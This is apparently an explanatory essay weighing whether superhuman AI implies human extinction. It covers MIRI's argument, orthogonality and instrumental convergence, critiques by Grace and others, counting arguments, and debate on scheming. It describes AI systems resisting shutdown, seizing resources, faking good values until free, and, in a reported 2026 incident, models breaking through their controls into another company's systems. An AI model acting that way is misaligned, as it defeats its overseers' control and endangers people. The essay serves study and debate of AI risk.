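# Does general AI capability imply human extinction? The inference, the evidence, and the difference between extinction and lesser harm

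## The claim, and the scale from harm to extinction

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems cause the death of every human being. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research nonprofit, expect this to happen if anyone uses methods like today's to build an AI far more capable than people. Their 2025 book is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its reviewer at Lawfare judged the central thesis unproven. Other researchers expect serious harm from AI, some of it global, but consider extinction a separate and much less likely outcome. Much of the disagreement is about how much can be concluded from an AI's capability alone.

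The best-known short expression of the worry is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023. In a single 22-word sentence, its signatories ask the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center kept the sentence short to make severe risks easier to discuss and to let experts see how many others took them seriously. This brevity also meant that signatories did not have to explain how extinction would come about.

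Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI, objected to this the same week in Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*, an essay that first ran in The Conversation. "Extinction is a very specific event which calls for very specific explanations," he wrote, and he put the burden of explaining on those who make the claim. He had gone through the eight categories of risk on the Center's website, including manipulation of the news, help for oppressive regimes and people's growing inability to govern themselves. Only weaponisation seemed to him like something that could kill all eight billion people, and its main example appeared to be chemical weapons, which he noted are already banned. His point about the ban is weak, since a ban does little against people who ignore it. The rest of his objection holds, because a list of terrible things doesn't explain how any of them would kill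 everyone. But he didn't show that nobody could supply the missing explanation.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains how people could turn very powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. The outcomes it describes go as far as biological weapons, crippled infrastructure and the fall of civilisation, but not the extinction its headline suggests. According to Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, told Wired that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence. She worries more about unreliable AI models being used to operate nuclear systems.

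Rob Reich said in November 2026 that he finds human extinction from AI implausible but can imagine AI causing catastrophes. Reich is associate director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI and Data Science and was a senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute in 2024 and 2025. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, make a similar distinction in Normal Tech's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* They think that societies badly underinvest in protection against catastrophes and that AI amplifies existing dangers such as biological attack, but they reject the further claim that AI poses an existential risk.

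### What the bare inference leaves out

In its simplest form, the inference is that if AI becomes able to do everything well, everyone will die. Hardly anyone states it that briefly, but a contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) comes close, predicting that AI will surpass human intelligence "across the board" in roughly five years and that "as a result" humanity could lose all its power and go extinct. A great deal would have to happen between AI surpassing human intelligence and humanity going extinct.

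The premise concerns general capability, the ability to perform well across many kinds of task rather than just one. As of late 2026, leading general-purpose systems assist with research mathematics and, running as agents, have broken into outside companies' networks. An Anthropic mathematician believes that he and the company's Claude have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, but the claim was still unverified when Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Axios that the models are becoming superhuman "in many of their capabilities", which is a much weaker claim than that they are becoming superhuman in all of them.

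A system's capability is what it can do, which is different from its disposition, meaning what it tends to aim at or do. A pharmacist knows how to poison people, for example, but isn't normally inclined to. People who expect extinction base their account of AI's disposition on two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would pursue similar means. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* summarizes the conclusion that a superintelligence (an AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every cognitive task) will collect resources and clear away obstacles whatever its goal, and that humans could be both. If this reasoning succeeds, almost any sufficiently capable system would have a dangerous disposition. If it fails, the inference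 from capability to extinction lacks a premise.

Even MIRI's spokesmen put the claim conditionally when they are careful. Aaron Scher of MIRI said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that superintelligence would go catastrophically wrong if humanity built it "with our current methods and our current understanding". The condition is about how well developers can shape what a system aims at, so better methods would change the forecast even if the system were just as capable.

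Capability alone does not give a hostile system opportunity either. The system also needs laboratories, money, machines, or people willing to act for it. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as Axios summarises it, finds that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. To do so, AI would have to become much better at long-term planning, concealment, evading oversight, resisting shutdown and gaining access to real-world systems. Most of these are skills, so growing capability may well deliver them, but access depends partly on how much of it people choose to give.

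In Shapira's debate transcript *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, the technology commentator Prakash Narayanan argues that no single AI system will take control of the future, because AI has many players and somebody has to pay for every data centre. This is a reason to doubt a quick and total victory by one system, but it is far too weak to support his probability of zero, since rival systems could also harm people together or as a side effect of fighting each other. Researchers on global risks usually sort humanity's defences into prevention, response (keeping a disaster from spreading) and resilience (living through it), and a disaster would have to get past all three to cause extinction.

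If an AI does get past the first two steps, humanity has lost control but is not yet extinct. The AI might kill everyone, kill most people through neglect, or leave them alone. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, finds that human extinction from any cause would take events that have been very improbable historically or have no precedent. That is a reason not to take this last step for granted, but superintelligence would also have no precedent, so history may be a poor guide to whether it would cause extinction.

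### Five outcomes

The words for bad outcomes are slippery enough that it helps to fix them.

| Outcome | Meaning | Who is alive afterwards | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local harm | Damage to particular people, firms or places | Nearly everyone | People |
| Global catastrophe | Harm on a world scale that leaves survivors | Most people, or at worst a small remnant | Usually people |
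| Civilisational collapse | Worldwide loss of government, industry and infrastructure | Survivors, perhaps very many | People, with few means |
| Disempowerment | Permanent loss of humanity's control over its own future | Anything from everyone to a few | Someone or something other than humanity |
| Extinction | The death of every human | Nobody | No human |

Local harm from AI systems has already happened. Financial Express' *Apocalypse vs acceleration* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models broke through their controls and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It also reports that Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed intrusions of their own in the following weeks. "Local" here refers to how far the damage spread, not to how alarming the behaviour was.

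Normal Tech gives a measure for a global catastrophe. In 2019, a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5% of the world economy. Eighty million is about 1% of humanity. Writers set different thresholds for a global catastrophe, and legislators set their own, in deaths or dollars. Wherever the threshold is set, the category is very wide. It includes even a disaster that killed nine people in ten, which would leave some 800 million alive, roughly the world's population in the mid-eighteenth century.

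Civilisation has never collapsed worldwide, but the end of the western Roman Empire is a regional example. The region lost its central government and much of its infrastructure and technology, and people there rebuilt. Death tolls are a poor predictor of collapse, since the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of medieval Europe's people without causing its civilisation to collapse.

Disempowerment fits least well on the scale from harm to extinction, because it is a loss of control, while the other outcomes are measured by damage. If AI systems ran the factories, armies, courts and laboratories, and no vote, strike or rebellion could ever change that, humanity would be disempowered even if nobody had died and people lived comfortably. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned of something like this when he wrote, in a post reported by Common Dreams, that the industry should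 not accept a "handover" of society to AI. By contrast, a pandemic that killed a billion people would leave the survivors in charge of what came next. Evidence that AI could take control is therefore not automatically evidence that it would kill people, and showing that AI could help kill millions provides little evidence that it could take control.

### "Existential catastrophe" and "doom"

Two popular terms each cover several of these levels. The first is "existential risk", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom brought into wide use in 2002. His paper *Existential Risks* includes both threats that could cause human extinction and threats that could destroy the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes a collapse without recovery and a dystopia without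 escape. An existential catastrophe can therefore leave billions of people alive, and permanent disempowerment would normally count as one.

The term also leaves out some catastrophes. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticizes Bostrom's threshold as needlessly high, because he classes horrors that humanity survives as "global endurable risks", however many people suffer in them. Read literally, Bostrom's definition might also exclude a world in which AI has killed every human and machines flourish, because machines built on Earth are arguably Earth-originating intelligent life, the term he uses. Ord's definition mostly avoids this problem by referring to "humanity" instead.

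Benthall (2026) took the title of *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* from a phrase by Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher, and asked which outcomes are similarly bad. One candidate is an eternity of totalitarianism, which the economist Bryan Caplan has written might be worse than extinction. Even if he is right, it still matters which of the two a forecaster is predicting, because they come about in different ways.

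"Doom" is an even looser term. Axios notes that some people who give a p(doom), a personal estimate of the probability of an AI disaster, mean literal extinction, while others include collapse or loss of control, but it still lists their numbers side by side. Prakash Narayanan told Shapira that there is a 5% chance of every human body being discarded for a silicon substrate by 2050, and a 0% chance of doom by the same year. Whether those figures conflict depends on whether a person without their body is dead, which the term "doom" is too vague to settle. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, was clearer in 2023 because he gave separate estimates. He gave about a 50% chance that humanity would have irreversibly damaged its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and headlines reported that figure. He gave only about a 20% chance of an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive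 control over the world against human wishes.

Estimates also change in meaning as people repeat them. Scher told TVW that the median researcher in the AI Impacts surveys sees a certain chance that the technology "kills us all". But the 2023 survey question that New Humanist describes covered extinction or permanent disempowerment, so a respondent who thought only disempowerment likely could have given the same answer as one who feared extinction.

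### The probability in parts

Risk analysts often multiply a hazard by what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable the exposed thing is. When Benthall tries this on AI, the exposure is plain enough: at most, all human lives from some early date until the sun burns out. What he cannot pin down is the hazard, because "AI" names no particular event. Breaking the event into stages helps with that:

P(extinction) = P(capable AI) × P(loss of control, given capable AI) × P(everyone dies, given both) + P(extinction by other routes)

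"Capable AI" means a system with general capability above some stated level, built by some stated date. "Loss of control" means the system takes control or causes people to lose it. The second factor includes the system's disposition, its opportunity and most of the human response. The third covers the step from defeat to death, including whatever resilience people have left. The last term covers every case where AI contributes to killing everyone without a prior loss of control to AI, so no case counts twice.

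The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of capable AI at 80%, of loss of control given capable AI at 25%, and of everyone's death given both at 20%. The probability of extinction by this route is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%. Adding half a percentage point for other routes brings the total to 4.5%. The same forecaster's probability of loss of control is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, or 20%, so they could honestly report either 4.5% or 20% as their p(doom).

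If capable AI were certain and the other factors stayed the same, the total would rise from 4.5% to 5.5%. If instead only the third factor rose, from 20% to 90%, the total would be 18.5%. With these numbers, proof that superhuman AI is coming would change the total less than a good argument about what it would do with a defeated humanity.

A defender of the bare inference could fairly reply that the factors are conditional and depend on how much capability the first one assumes. For a system slightly better than human experts, 25% might be too high. Yudkowsky and Soares would put the second and third factors close to one for a system that outthinks every institution on Earth. Greater capability would then raise the whole product, and the inference would hold. But it would depend on their beliefs about goals and about the use a superintelligence has for living people, and those beliefs need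 their own support.

The other routes do not require a hostile machine. A group of people might use AI to design and release several pathogens at once, or a government might trust a faulty model with nuclear weapons. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose two writers doubt that AI agents act of their own volition, points out that software need not be autonomous "to do terrible damage". In these cases, the disposition that matters is human, and the AI contributes ability. Most of these routes, if they succeeded, would end in a global catastrophe. To cause extinction, the pathogens or the war would also have to kill the people nobody was targeting.

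## The argument that superhuman ability leads to extinction by default

The missing premise about disposition has a history in print. It runs from a 2008 conference paper by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, through a 2012 paper by Nick Bostrom, to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. MIRI's *The Problem*, a web essay from the same year as the book, puts the conclusion most bluntly. If governments don't step in, MIRI considers human extinction "the default outcome", and its research leadership puts the probability above 90% without an aggressive policy response soon. "By default" means unless somebody does something specific to prevent it. Assembled from these texts, the argument has five steps:

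1. Developers build an AI far more capable than people, and it works persistently towards long-term outcomes.
2. Its final goals differ from the ones its developers intended, and human welfare isn't among them.
3. Almost whatever those goals are, it can achieve them better with more matter, energy and control.
4. It is able to take these things even if people resist.
5. Its use of them leaves Earth unable to keep people alive.

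### A chess robot and its off switch

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that a system with a harmless goal can still do harm. It describes "drives", which are tendencies that an advanced AI will have "unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro's example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his talk on the paper, is a robot that cares only about playing chess. If someone switches it off, it plays no more chess, so a robot that can foresee this has a reason to stop them. It can play better with more computing power, which gives it a reason to break into other machines. It also has a reason to improve its own code, though it would do so carefully, because an edit that accidentally changed its goal would be a disaster by its present standards. The robot doesn't have to fear death or be greedy to do any of this, as long as it can recognize what helps it play chess.

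Omohundro also explained why he expected machines to pursue goals so consistently. If you prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, you could drive in circles forever, burning fuel without ending up anywhere better. According to a theorem in economics, an agent is vulnerable to such losses unless it acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of a utility function, which scores every outcome on a single scale. Omohundro argued that a machine able to rewrite itself would look for inconsistencies like these in its preferences and remove them, and so behave more and more like the rational agent of economic theory.

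Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, objects to describing existing AIs in this way. The objection is fair for ordinary chess programs, which search through possible moves and have no way to consider an off switch. MIRI uses Stockfish, the top chess program, to make a narrower point, which is that it keeps playing to win and adapts its plans to whatever the opponent does. MIRI thinks that long, difficult tasks in the real world take the same persistence, and that an AI with this persistence and a broad understanding of the world would treat an attempt to switch it off as one more obstacle. The argument is about general capability because it depends on that broad understanding.

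### Orthogonality

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) claimed that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. This claim, which he called the orthogonality thesis, responds to the objection that a truly intelligent machine would see that playing chess isn't worth a human life. On this view, a superintelligence could want nothing except to calculate the decimals of pi or count the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom allowed for a few exceptions. For example, a very simple mind may not have the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

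The argument depends heavily on its definition of intelligence. Bostrom meant "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which is roughly being good at getting what you want. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a pinprick on a Wednesday. This preference may be irrational, but he may still be excellent at planning.

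David Hume held that beliefs can't motivate anyone without some desire. If he was right, knowledge alone would not give an AI good motives. But Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on this view. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate those who hold them, an AI might have desires strong enough to override them, or become extremely intelligent without forming those beliefs. Or its mind might be so alien that it has nothing we would recognize as a belief or a desire.

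The thesis is about which goals are possible and doesn't make any of them likely. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* points out that possible designs also include nice AIs. Bostrom himself added that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might not be easy in practice. So orthogonality removes one source of comfort, the hope that intelligence brings kindness, but leaves open what a real system would want.

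MIRI argues that extinction is likely, not just possible, because of how developers build AI today. Developers adjust a huge neural network until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing goals into it, and different goals could produce the same good behaviour during training. MIRI compares this to natural selection, which "trained" our ancestors only to pass on their genes. Humans ended up with a taste for sweet and fatty foods, which was a decent guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. The analogy shows that a training process can miss its target. It is weaker evidence about how far a different process would miss, and MIRI grants that deep learning is much less random than natural selection.

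### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is meant to help predict what a superintelligence would do even if nobody can say what it would want. He discussed five means that most agents would have reason to pursue, and cases in which each one stops being useful.

| Means | Why it serves most goals | When it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in existence | The agent can go on working towards its goal | A copy could do the work just as well |
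| Keeping its final goals | A future self with other goals would work for something else | A change of goals would win the trust of partners |
| Getting smarter | Better decisions achieve more | Thinking costs more than it gains, or good advice is available |
| Better technology | The same inputs produce more | The technology costs more to develop than it is worth |
| More resources | Matter and energy can serve almost any purpose | Expansion is expensive, or rivals already hold everything |

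The sea squirt is a real exception. Its larva swims until it finds a good rock, attaches itself for life, and then digests part of its own brain, which it no longer needs. Bostrom also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble, and nobody thinks they have a drive to file them. Similarly, an AI could resist shutdown without feeling anything about it.

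Bostrom argues that the danger depends on the agent's situation. An AI whose goal is to calculate decimals of pi might cooperate with people for as long as that produces more decimals. If it reached a position where destroying humanity would produce more, its behaviour would change at once. Greater capability makes such a position easier to reach, so ability matters to the argument even though Bostrom begins by separating it from goals. Later theorems about power-seeking formalise parts of this idea.

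### Death as a side effect

So far the argument gives an AI reasons to take things, but no reason to kill everyone. Its central claim is that an AI could cause extinction without having such a reason. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". MIRI compares our position to that of crabgrass on a construction site, where the builders don't hate the crabgrass but have no reason to build around it.

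MIRI lists three ways a superintelligence could cause human extinction. First, it could divert the air, water, sunlight and food that people need, and in a slogan MIRI repeats, "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Second, it might kill people because they could build a rival superintelligence with different goals. Third, its machinery might multiply so fast that the waste and heat made the planet uninhabitable. Only in the second case would the AI kill people on purpose, and it would do so to prevent competition.

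On this view, human survival, rather than extinction, needs an explanation. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, an essay on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers the hope that an AI might keep people around because they are useful for something it values. Its example is an AI that values symmetry. Human bodies are symmetrical, and humans make lots of car wheels, which are also symmetrical, but the AI could arrange the same atoms into far more symmetrical things. If for some odd reason it did need humans, it could clone the most symmetrical one and keep the copies in something like a factory farm. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people will live well only if an AI cares about them at least a little.

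MIRI gives the same answer to economists who expect a superintelligence to trade with us. Under the law of comparative advantage, even someone who is better at everything can gain from trading with someone worse at everything. But people stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars, and many horses were slaughtered for glue. Horses did not die out, but MIRI attributes their survival to human sentiment, which fits its claim that the weaker party needs someone to care about it. The example also shows that becoming economically useless doesn't by itself lead to extinction.

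### The waste-heat example

MIRI gives no figures for heat, but we can estimate them from basic physics. Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. A body radiates energy at a rate proportional to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts from the Sun and radiates the same amount, which corresponds to an effective radiating temperature of about 255 kelvin (K). That is colder than the ground because much of the radiation leaves from high in the atmosphere.

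Now suppose an AI's industry releases another 1.2 × 10^17 watts. Earth must then radiate twice as much to stay in balance, so:

new temperature = 255 K × 2^(1/4) ≈ 255 K × 1.19 ≈ 303 K

The result, 303 K (30 °C), is the planet's effective temperature. The surface today is about 33 degrees warmer than the effective temperature because of the greenhouse effect. If that gap stayed the same, the average surface temperature would be about 63 °C. Farming would be impossible, and people could survive only inside cooled shelters for as long as the cooling and the food lasted. An industry a tenth as large would warm the planet by about 6 degrees, which would be terrible but is much less clearly fatal to everyone.

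People today use about 2 × 10^13 watts, so the larger industry would need 6,000 times as much power, or between 12 and 13 doublings. At 2.3% growth a year, that takes about 380 years. If the machinery doubled every month from today's total, it would take about 13 months. MIRI suggests that Earth could become uninhabitable "within a few months". To reach this heat output in four months, the machinery would have to double roughly every ten days. The oceans would slow the warming a little further. At full output, the extra heat would warm their top hundred metres by about two degrees a month.

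The growth also needs a source of energy from outside Earth's normal heat budget, such as nuclear fusion or sunlight collected in space. Solar panels on the ground mostly use energy that would have heated the planet anyway, though covering farmland with them would starve people. Physics can show what the extra heat would do, but the example also assumes that the AI builds on Earth rather than in space, that nobody stops it, and that the heat isn't a problem for it. The last assumption is less certain than it looks, because computers need cooling too. The AI must also be indifferent to people, since one that cared even slightly might put its factories somewhere else.

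### "Intelligence" in two senses

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control relies on general intelligence, the broad kind that lets people stop in the middle of a project and ask whether it is worth doing. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which only finds the means to a given end. Müller and Cannon argue that if the word has the same meaning throughout, at least one of these two premises is false.

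One reply draws on Bostrom's paper, which defines intelligence as instrumental reasoning because that kind matters most for predicting what a system will do. A machine that excels at forecasting, engineering and persuasion could be very dangerous even if it never evaluates whether its goal is good. If it did, it would need some standard to judge by, and that standard might be the goal itself.

The argument can seemingly be stated using one sense of the word, but its defenders then have to claim that instrumental skill is enough to outmanoeuvre humanity in politics, science and war, and that this skill can exist without whatever leads people to revise their aims. Nobody has built such a system, so both claims remain open. Today's language models can discuss ethics fluently, but as MIRI points out, a system can pass an ethics test without having the values it describes.

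### Goals that are slightly wrong

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) of the research group AI Impacts points out that people's values also differ from one another, and that most of us don't regard a future shaped by someone else's values as a catastrophe. An AI's values only have to fall within some acceptable range, so it is not enough to show that developers can't align an AI perfectly. Proponents of the argument must also show that the AI's values will fall outside that range, and nobody knows how wide it is.

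Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that value is fragile, because leaving out a single component, such as our dislike of boredom, could produce a future in which the same perfect day repeats forever. Grace replies that a face without a nose also looks very wrong, but image generators trained on many faces hardly ever leave out the nose, though a child drawing from memory does. She thinks a system trained on many examples of human values might get similarly close. She allows for one serious exception, an AI that understands its situation and fakes good values until it is free to pursue its real goals, which could be almost anything.

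In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that niceness isn't a single scale. An AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't therefore 95% nice, and its good behaviour in training may be a poor guide to what it would do with vastly more options. They also think an AI's other preferences would distort any small concern it had for people. It might keep humans but edit them to suit itself, or put digital copies of their brains in a simulation and leave them alone there.

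This is a reasonable answer to the hope that a nearly right AI would produce a nearly ideal world. It is a weaker argument for extinction, because people are still alive in several of these awful futures, such as the endlessly repeated perfect day. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* also leaves unclear whether people survive, because it concludes with an "extinction-level bad future". Extinction would require an AI to be completely indifferent to people, or to care about them in a way so strange that it leaves nobody alive. Yudkowsky and Soares do expect something close to indifference, and they offer their examples as illustrations rather than predictions.

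### Goals that are weak or short

Grace also doubts that capable systems must pursue goals as single-mindedly as the argument requires. A thermostat pushes a room towards 20 °C, and a more capable one might also open the windows. Only a system that pursued the goal much further would buy research laboratories and build a mining empire to keep the room at that temperature. She calls systems that promote a goal without being full maximizers "pseudo-agents", and suggests that a useful one might run Walmart's business strategy very well without any plan to seize the world's resources for Walmart. If maximizers tend to produce unpleasant surprises, customers have a reason to buy systems that pursue goals less aggressively.

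She also questions whether inconsistent systems would make themselves into maximizers, as Omohundro expected. A system with circular preferences might fix one inconsistency by changing how it values oranges, but create a new circle in the process. Grace suspects that such failures are less common than improvements, but the theorem doesn't establish how quickly a real system would become consistent, or whether it ever would.

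MIRI answers that solving problems over long periods is "essentially the same thing" as goal-oriented behaviour. Events since 2022 partly support this. Grace described a possible world in which customers mostly wanted systems that turn inputs into outputs, but companies have since worked hard on agents, some of which have broken into outside networks. However, an agent can pursue an assigned task persistently without having goals for what happens after the task ends. MIRI moves rather quickly from persistence within a task to a lasting interest in controlling the future.

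An AI's time horizon also matters. Grace notes that a player who only wants to win the current timed chess game shouldn't spend that time raising money for better chess. Bostrom found that discounting the future wouldn't by itself make an agent stop expanding at some later date, because the discount shrinks both what the agent would give up to expand later and what it would gain. But a delay between giving something up and gaining from it still makes the gain worth less to the agent. If an AI's concern halves every day, a benefit that arrives in 30 days is worth about a billionth as much to it as the same benefit today.

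Grace has a separate doubt about step four. Human power comes mostly from knowledge that people have built up and shared, so a genius in the Stone Age could do much less than an average person today. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann working on it. Grace therefore wouldn't expect one AI somewhat smarter than a person to match a whole society. MIRI is describing a much stronger system, equivalent at minimum to a small nation of brilliant scientists thinking 10,000 times faster than humans. At that speed they would do nearly 200 years of thinking every week, although MIRI accepts that waiting for experiments would slow them down. Both could be right, because they describe different levels of capability.

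### Some resources or all of them

A determined agent may need few resources to reach its goal and still seek more. Bostrom discusses an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. It could stop after the thirty-second, but it can never be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it might keep acquiring resources to recheck its count.

This depends heavily on whether further checks have a downside, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose success is worth one point to the AI, it is 99.9% sure it has succeeded, and further checks would make it 99.99% sure. The checks are then worth 0.0009 points. If they have no downside and the AI has nothing better to do, a strict maximizer will run them and then look for more. But a downside of 0.001 points would be enough to stop it, whether this came from the electricity used, a mild aversion to doing damage, or the risk of provoking people.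 An AI satisfied with 99% certainty would not run the checks at all.

Bostrom himself stated this condition, writing that the endless checking happens only if there is "no relevant cost". He expected expansion to become much easier as technology matured, especially once space probes could copy themselves, and he thought that even an AI that cared about one small region would gather resources elsewhere to protect it. A superintelligence with no rivals and easy ways to expand could therefore plausibly want unlimited resources. That doesn't determine whether it would take the resources people need or spare them at a small loss to itself.

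### Replies from 2025 and 2026

Lawfare's review says that the book leaves three questions unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The argument's five steps don't include the last question. Weaker AIs might cause accidents that frighten governments into acting, or help researchers solve alignment in time. MIRI expects little from this, because an AI that can't take over is in a different situation from one that can, and an alignment method has to work on the first AI that can.

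MIRI's answer makes its thesis hard to test. If a weak AI behaves badly, this seems to support the thesis, but if it behaves well, MIRI can reply that it is still too weak for its good behaviour to mean much. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* includes *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in its list of critiques. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the book's argument "completely abstract"; the reviewer had hoped to learn how modern AI systems work. The thesis could still be true, but 90% is surprisingly high for a chain of reasoning that nobody can check in advance.

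Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a broader criticism. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, and a habit of describing AI as if it were human. One paper in their sample predicts that AI will develop motivations as it becomes aware of "its own mortality". The criticism about describing AI as human doesn't apply to Bostrom's version, in which an AI protects itself without having any feelings about death. Their search, run in September 2024, could not have included Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Their complaint that writers neglect infrastructure and politics is a bigger problem for the argument, since step four depends on both.

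The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks much of this debate is about the wrong danger. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that the fundamental problem is the power superintelligence would give to whoever uses it, along with easier access to dangerous technologies. He says many people find a rogue AI implausible and wrongly dismiss existential risk as a result. If he is right, refuting the default argument would not rule out extinction by other routes.

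## Whether most goals lead to destruction: counting arguments and theorems

The orthogonality thesis allows for kind superintelligences as well as deadly ones, so it can't show by itself that extinction is likely. Some writers supplement it with a counting argument, which treats an outcome as likely because most of the possibilities lead to it. The essay *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the example of a superintelligence that could have any of a vast range of goals, only a tiny fraction of which are compatible with our survival. On this argument, we should expect training to produce a goal that isn't compatible with our survival unless we have a good reason to think otherwise.

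Sceptics can also make a counting argument. Conquering the world is extremely hard, and most possible minds couldn't do it. Human beings are general intelligences, and none of the about eight billion of us can. By this count, an AI picked at random would almost certainly be too weak to kill everyone, whatever its goals.

These two counts are compatible because one is about goals and the other is about ability. It could be true that most possible AIs are both hostile and helpless. But each side treats the outcome the other expects as the rare one, and each assumes that a real AI will resemble a random draw from all possible AIs.

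### How the answer depends on the counting

Suppose an AI could have only three goals: calculating digits of pi, making paperclips, or helping people flourish. Suppose also that either of the first two would lead it to kill everyone. If each goal is equally likely, the probability of extinction is two in three. But this probability depends on how we count the goals, even if the AI stays the same. If we count making paperclips in each of 998 colours as a separate goal, 999 of the 1,000 goals are deadly, and the probability rises to 99.9%. If we instead count paperclips as one goal and divide human flourishing into 998, it falls to 0.2%.

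There are infinitely many possible goals, so we can't simply count them. We need a measure, which is a rule for how much weight each group of possibilities gets, and different measures can give very different answers. Let *w* be the share of an AI's concern that goes to human welfare, from 0 to 1, and suppose it spares us if *w* is above 0.01. If every value of *w* is equally likely, we survive with 99% probability. If we don't even know how many zeros *w* starts with, we could instead treat each tenfold range from one ten-billionth to one as equally likely. Only two of these ten ranges are above 0.01, so our chance of survival is 20%. Yudkowsky and Soares would object to treating niceness as a single number, but more realistic descriptions of an AI's goals would give us more ways to choose a measure.

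What matters is how likely training is to produce each goal. We can write this as odds:

odds of a deadly goal = (number of deadly goals ÷ number of safe goals) × (chance of a typical deadly goal ÷ chance of a typical safe goal)

Suppose there are a million deadly goals for every safe one, but training is ten million times as likely to produce a typical safe goal as a typical deadly one. The odds of a deadly goal are then 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. If training is only a thousand times as likely to produce the typical safe goal, the odds of a deadly goal are 1,000 to 1. A large count of deadly goals therefore matters if training favours safe goals only weakly, and nobody has measured how strongly it favours them.

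In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares these arguments to one that creationists use against evolution. Creationists argue that so few of the possible amino acid sequences would make a working protein that nature could never have found one at random. But neither natural selection nor AI training searches at random. The comparison is fair, but less reassuring than it first seems. A selection process tends to produce what it selects for, and AI developers mostly select for good behaviour, but people disagree about whether good behaviour in training comes from good goals.

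### Belrose and Pope on scheming

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) is the best-known attack on this style of reasoning. It criticizes an argument that AI is likely to scheme, which means planning to escape and gain power while deceiving people about its aims. The argument comes from a report by Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher. According to the argument, a schemer could have a huge variety of final goals, since pretending to be well-behaved would help with nearly all of them, whereas an AI that isn't a schemer must have benign motives. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers, which supposedly makes scheming likely.

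Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn, because they would overfit, doing well on their training examples but badly on new ones. If a network sees the answers to 15 of 20 yes-or-no questions in training, there are 2^5 = 32 ways to answer the other five, and only one is completely correct. With 1,000 unseen questions, the number of ways to answer has 302 digits, and nearly all of them are about as good as guessing. Counting would lead us to expect a network to do terribly on new questions. Well-trained networks often do well on them because training doesn't pick at random among all the answers that fit the training examples.

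Even a critic of the essay accepted that it was wrong to treat every goal as equally likely. Carlsmith's report also has a looser version of the argument, in which so many goals would lead to scheming that training could easily end up with one of them. This version doesn't assume that all goals are equally likely, so it is harder to refute. But the same critic thought it was only weak evidence, since equally loose reasoning would make us expect overfitting.

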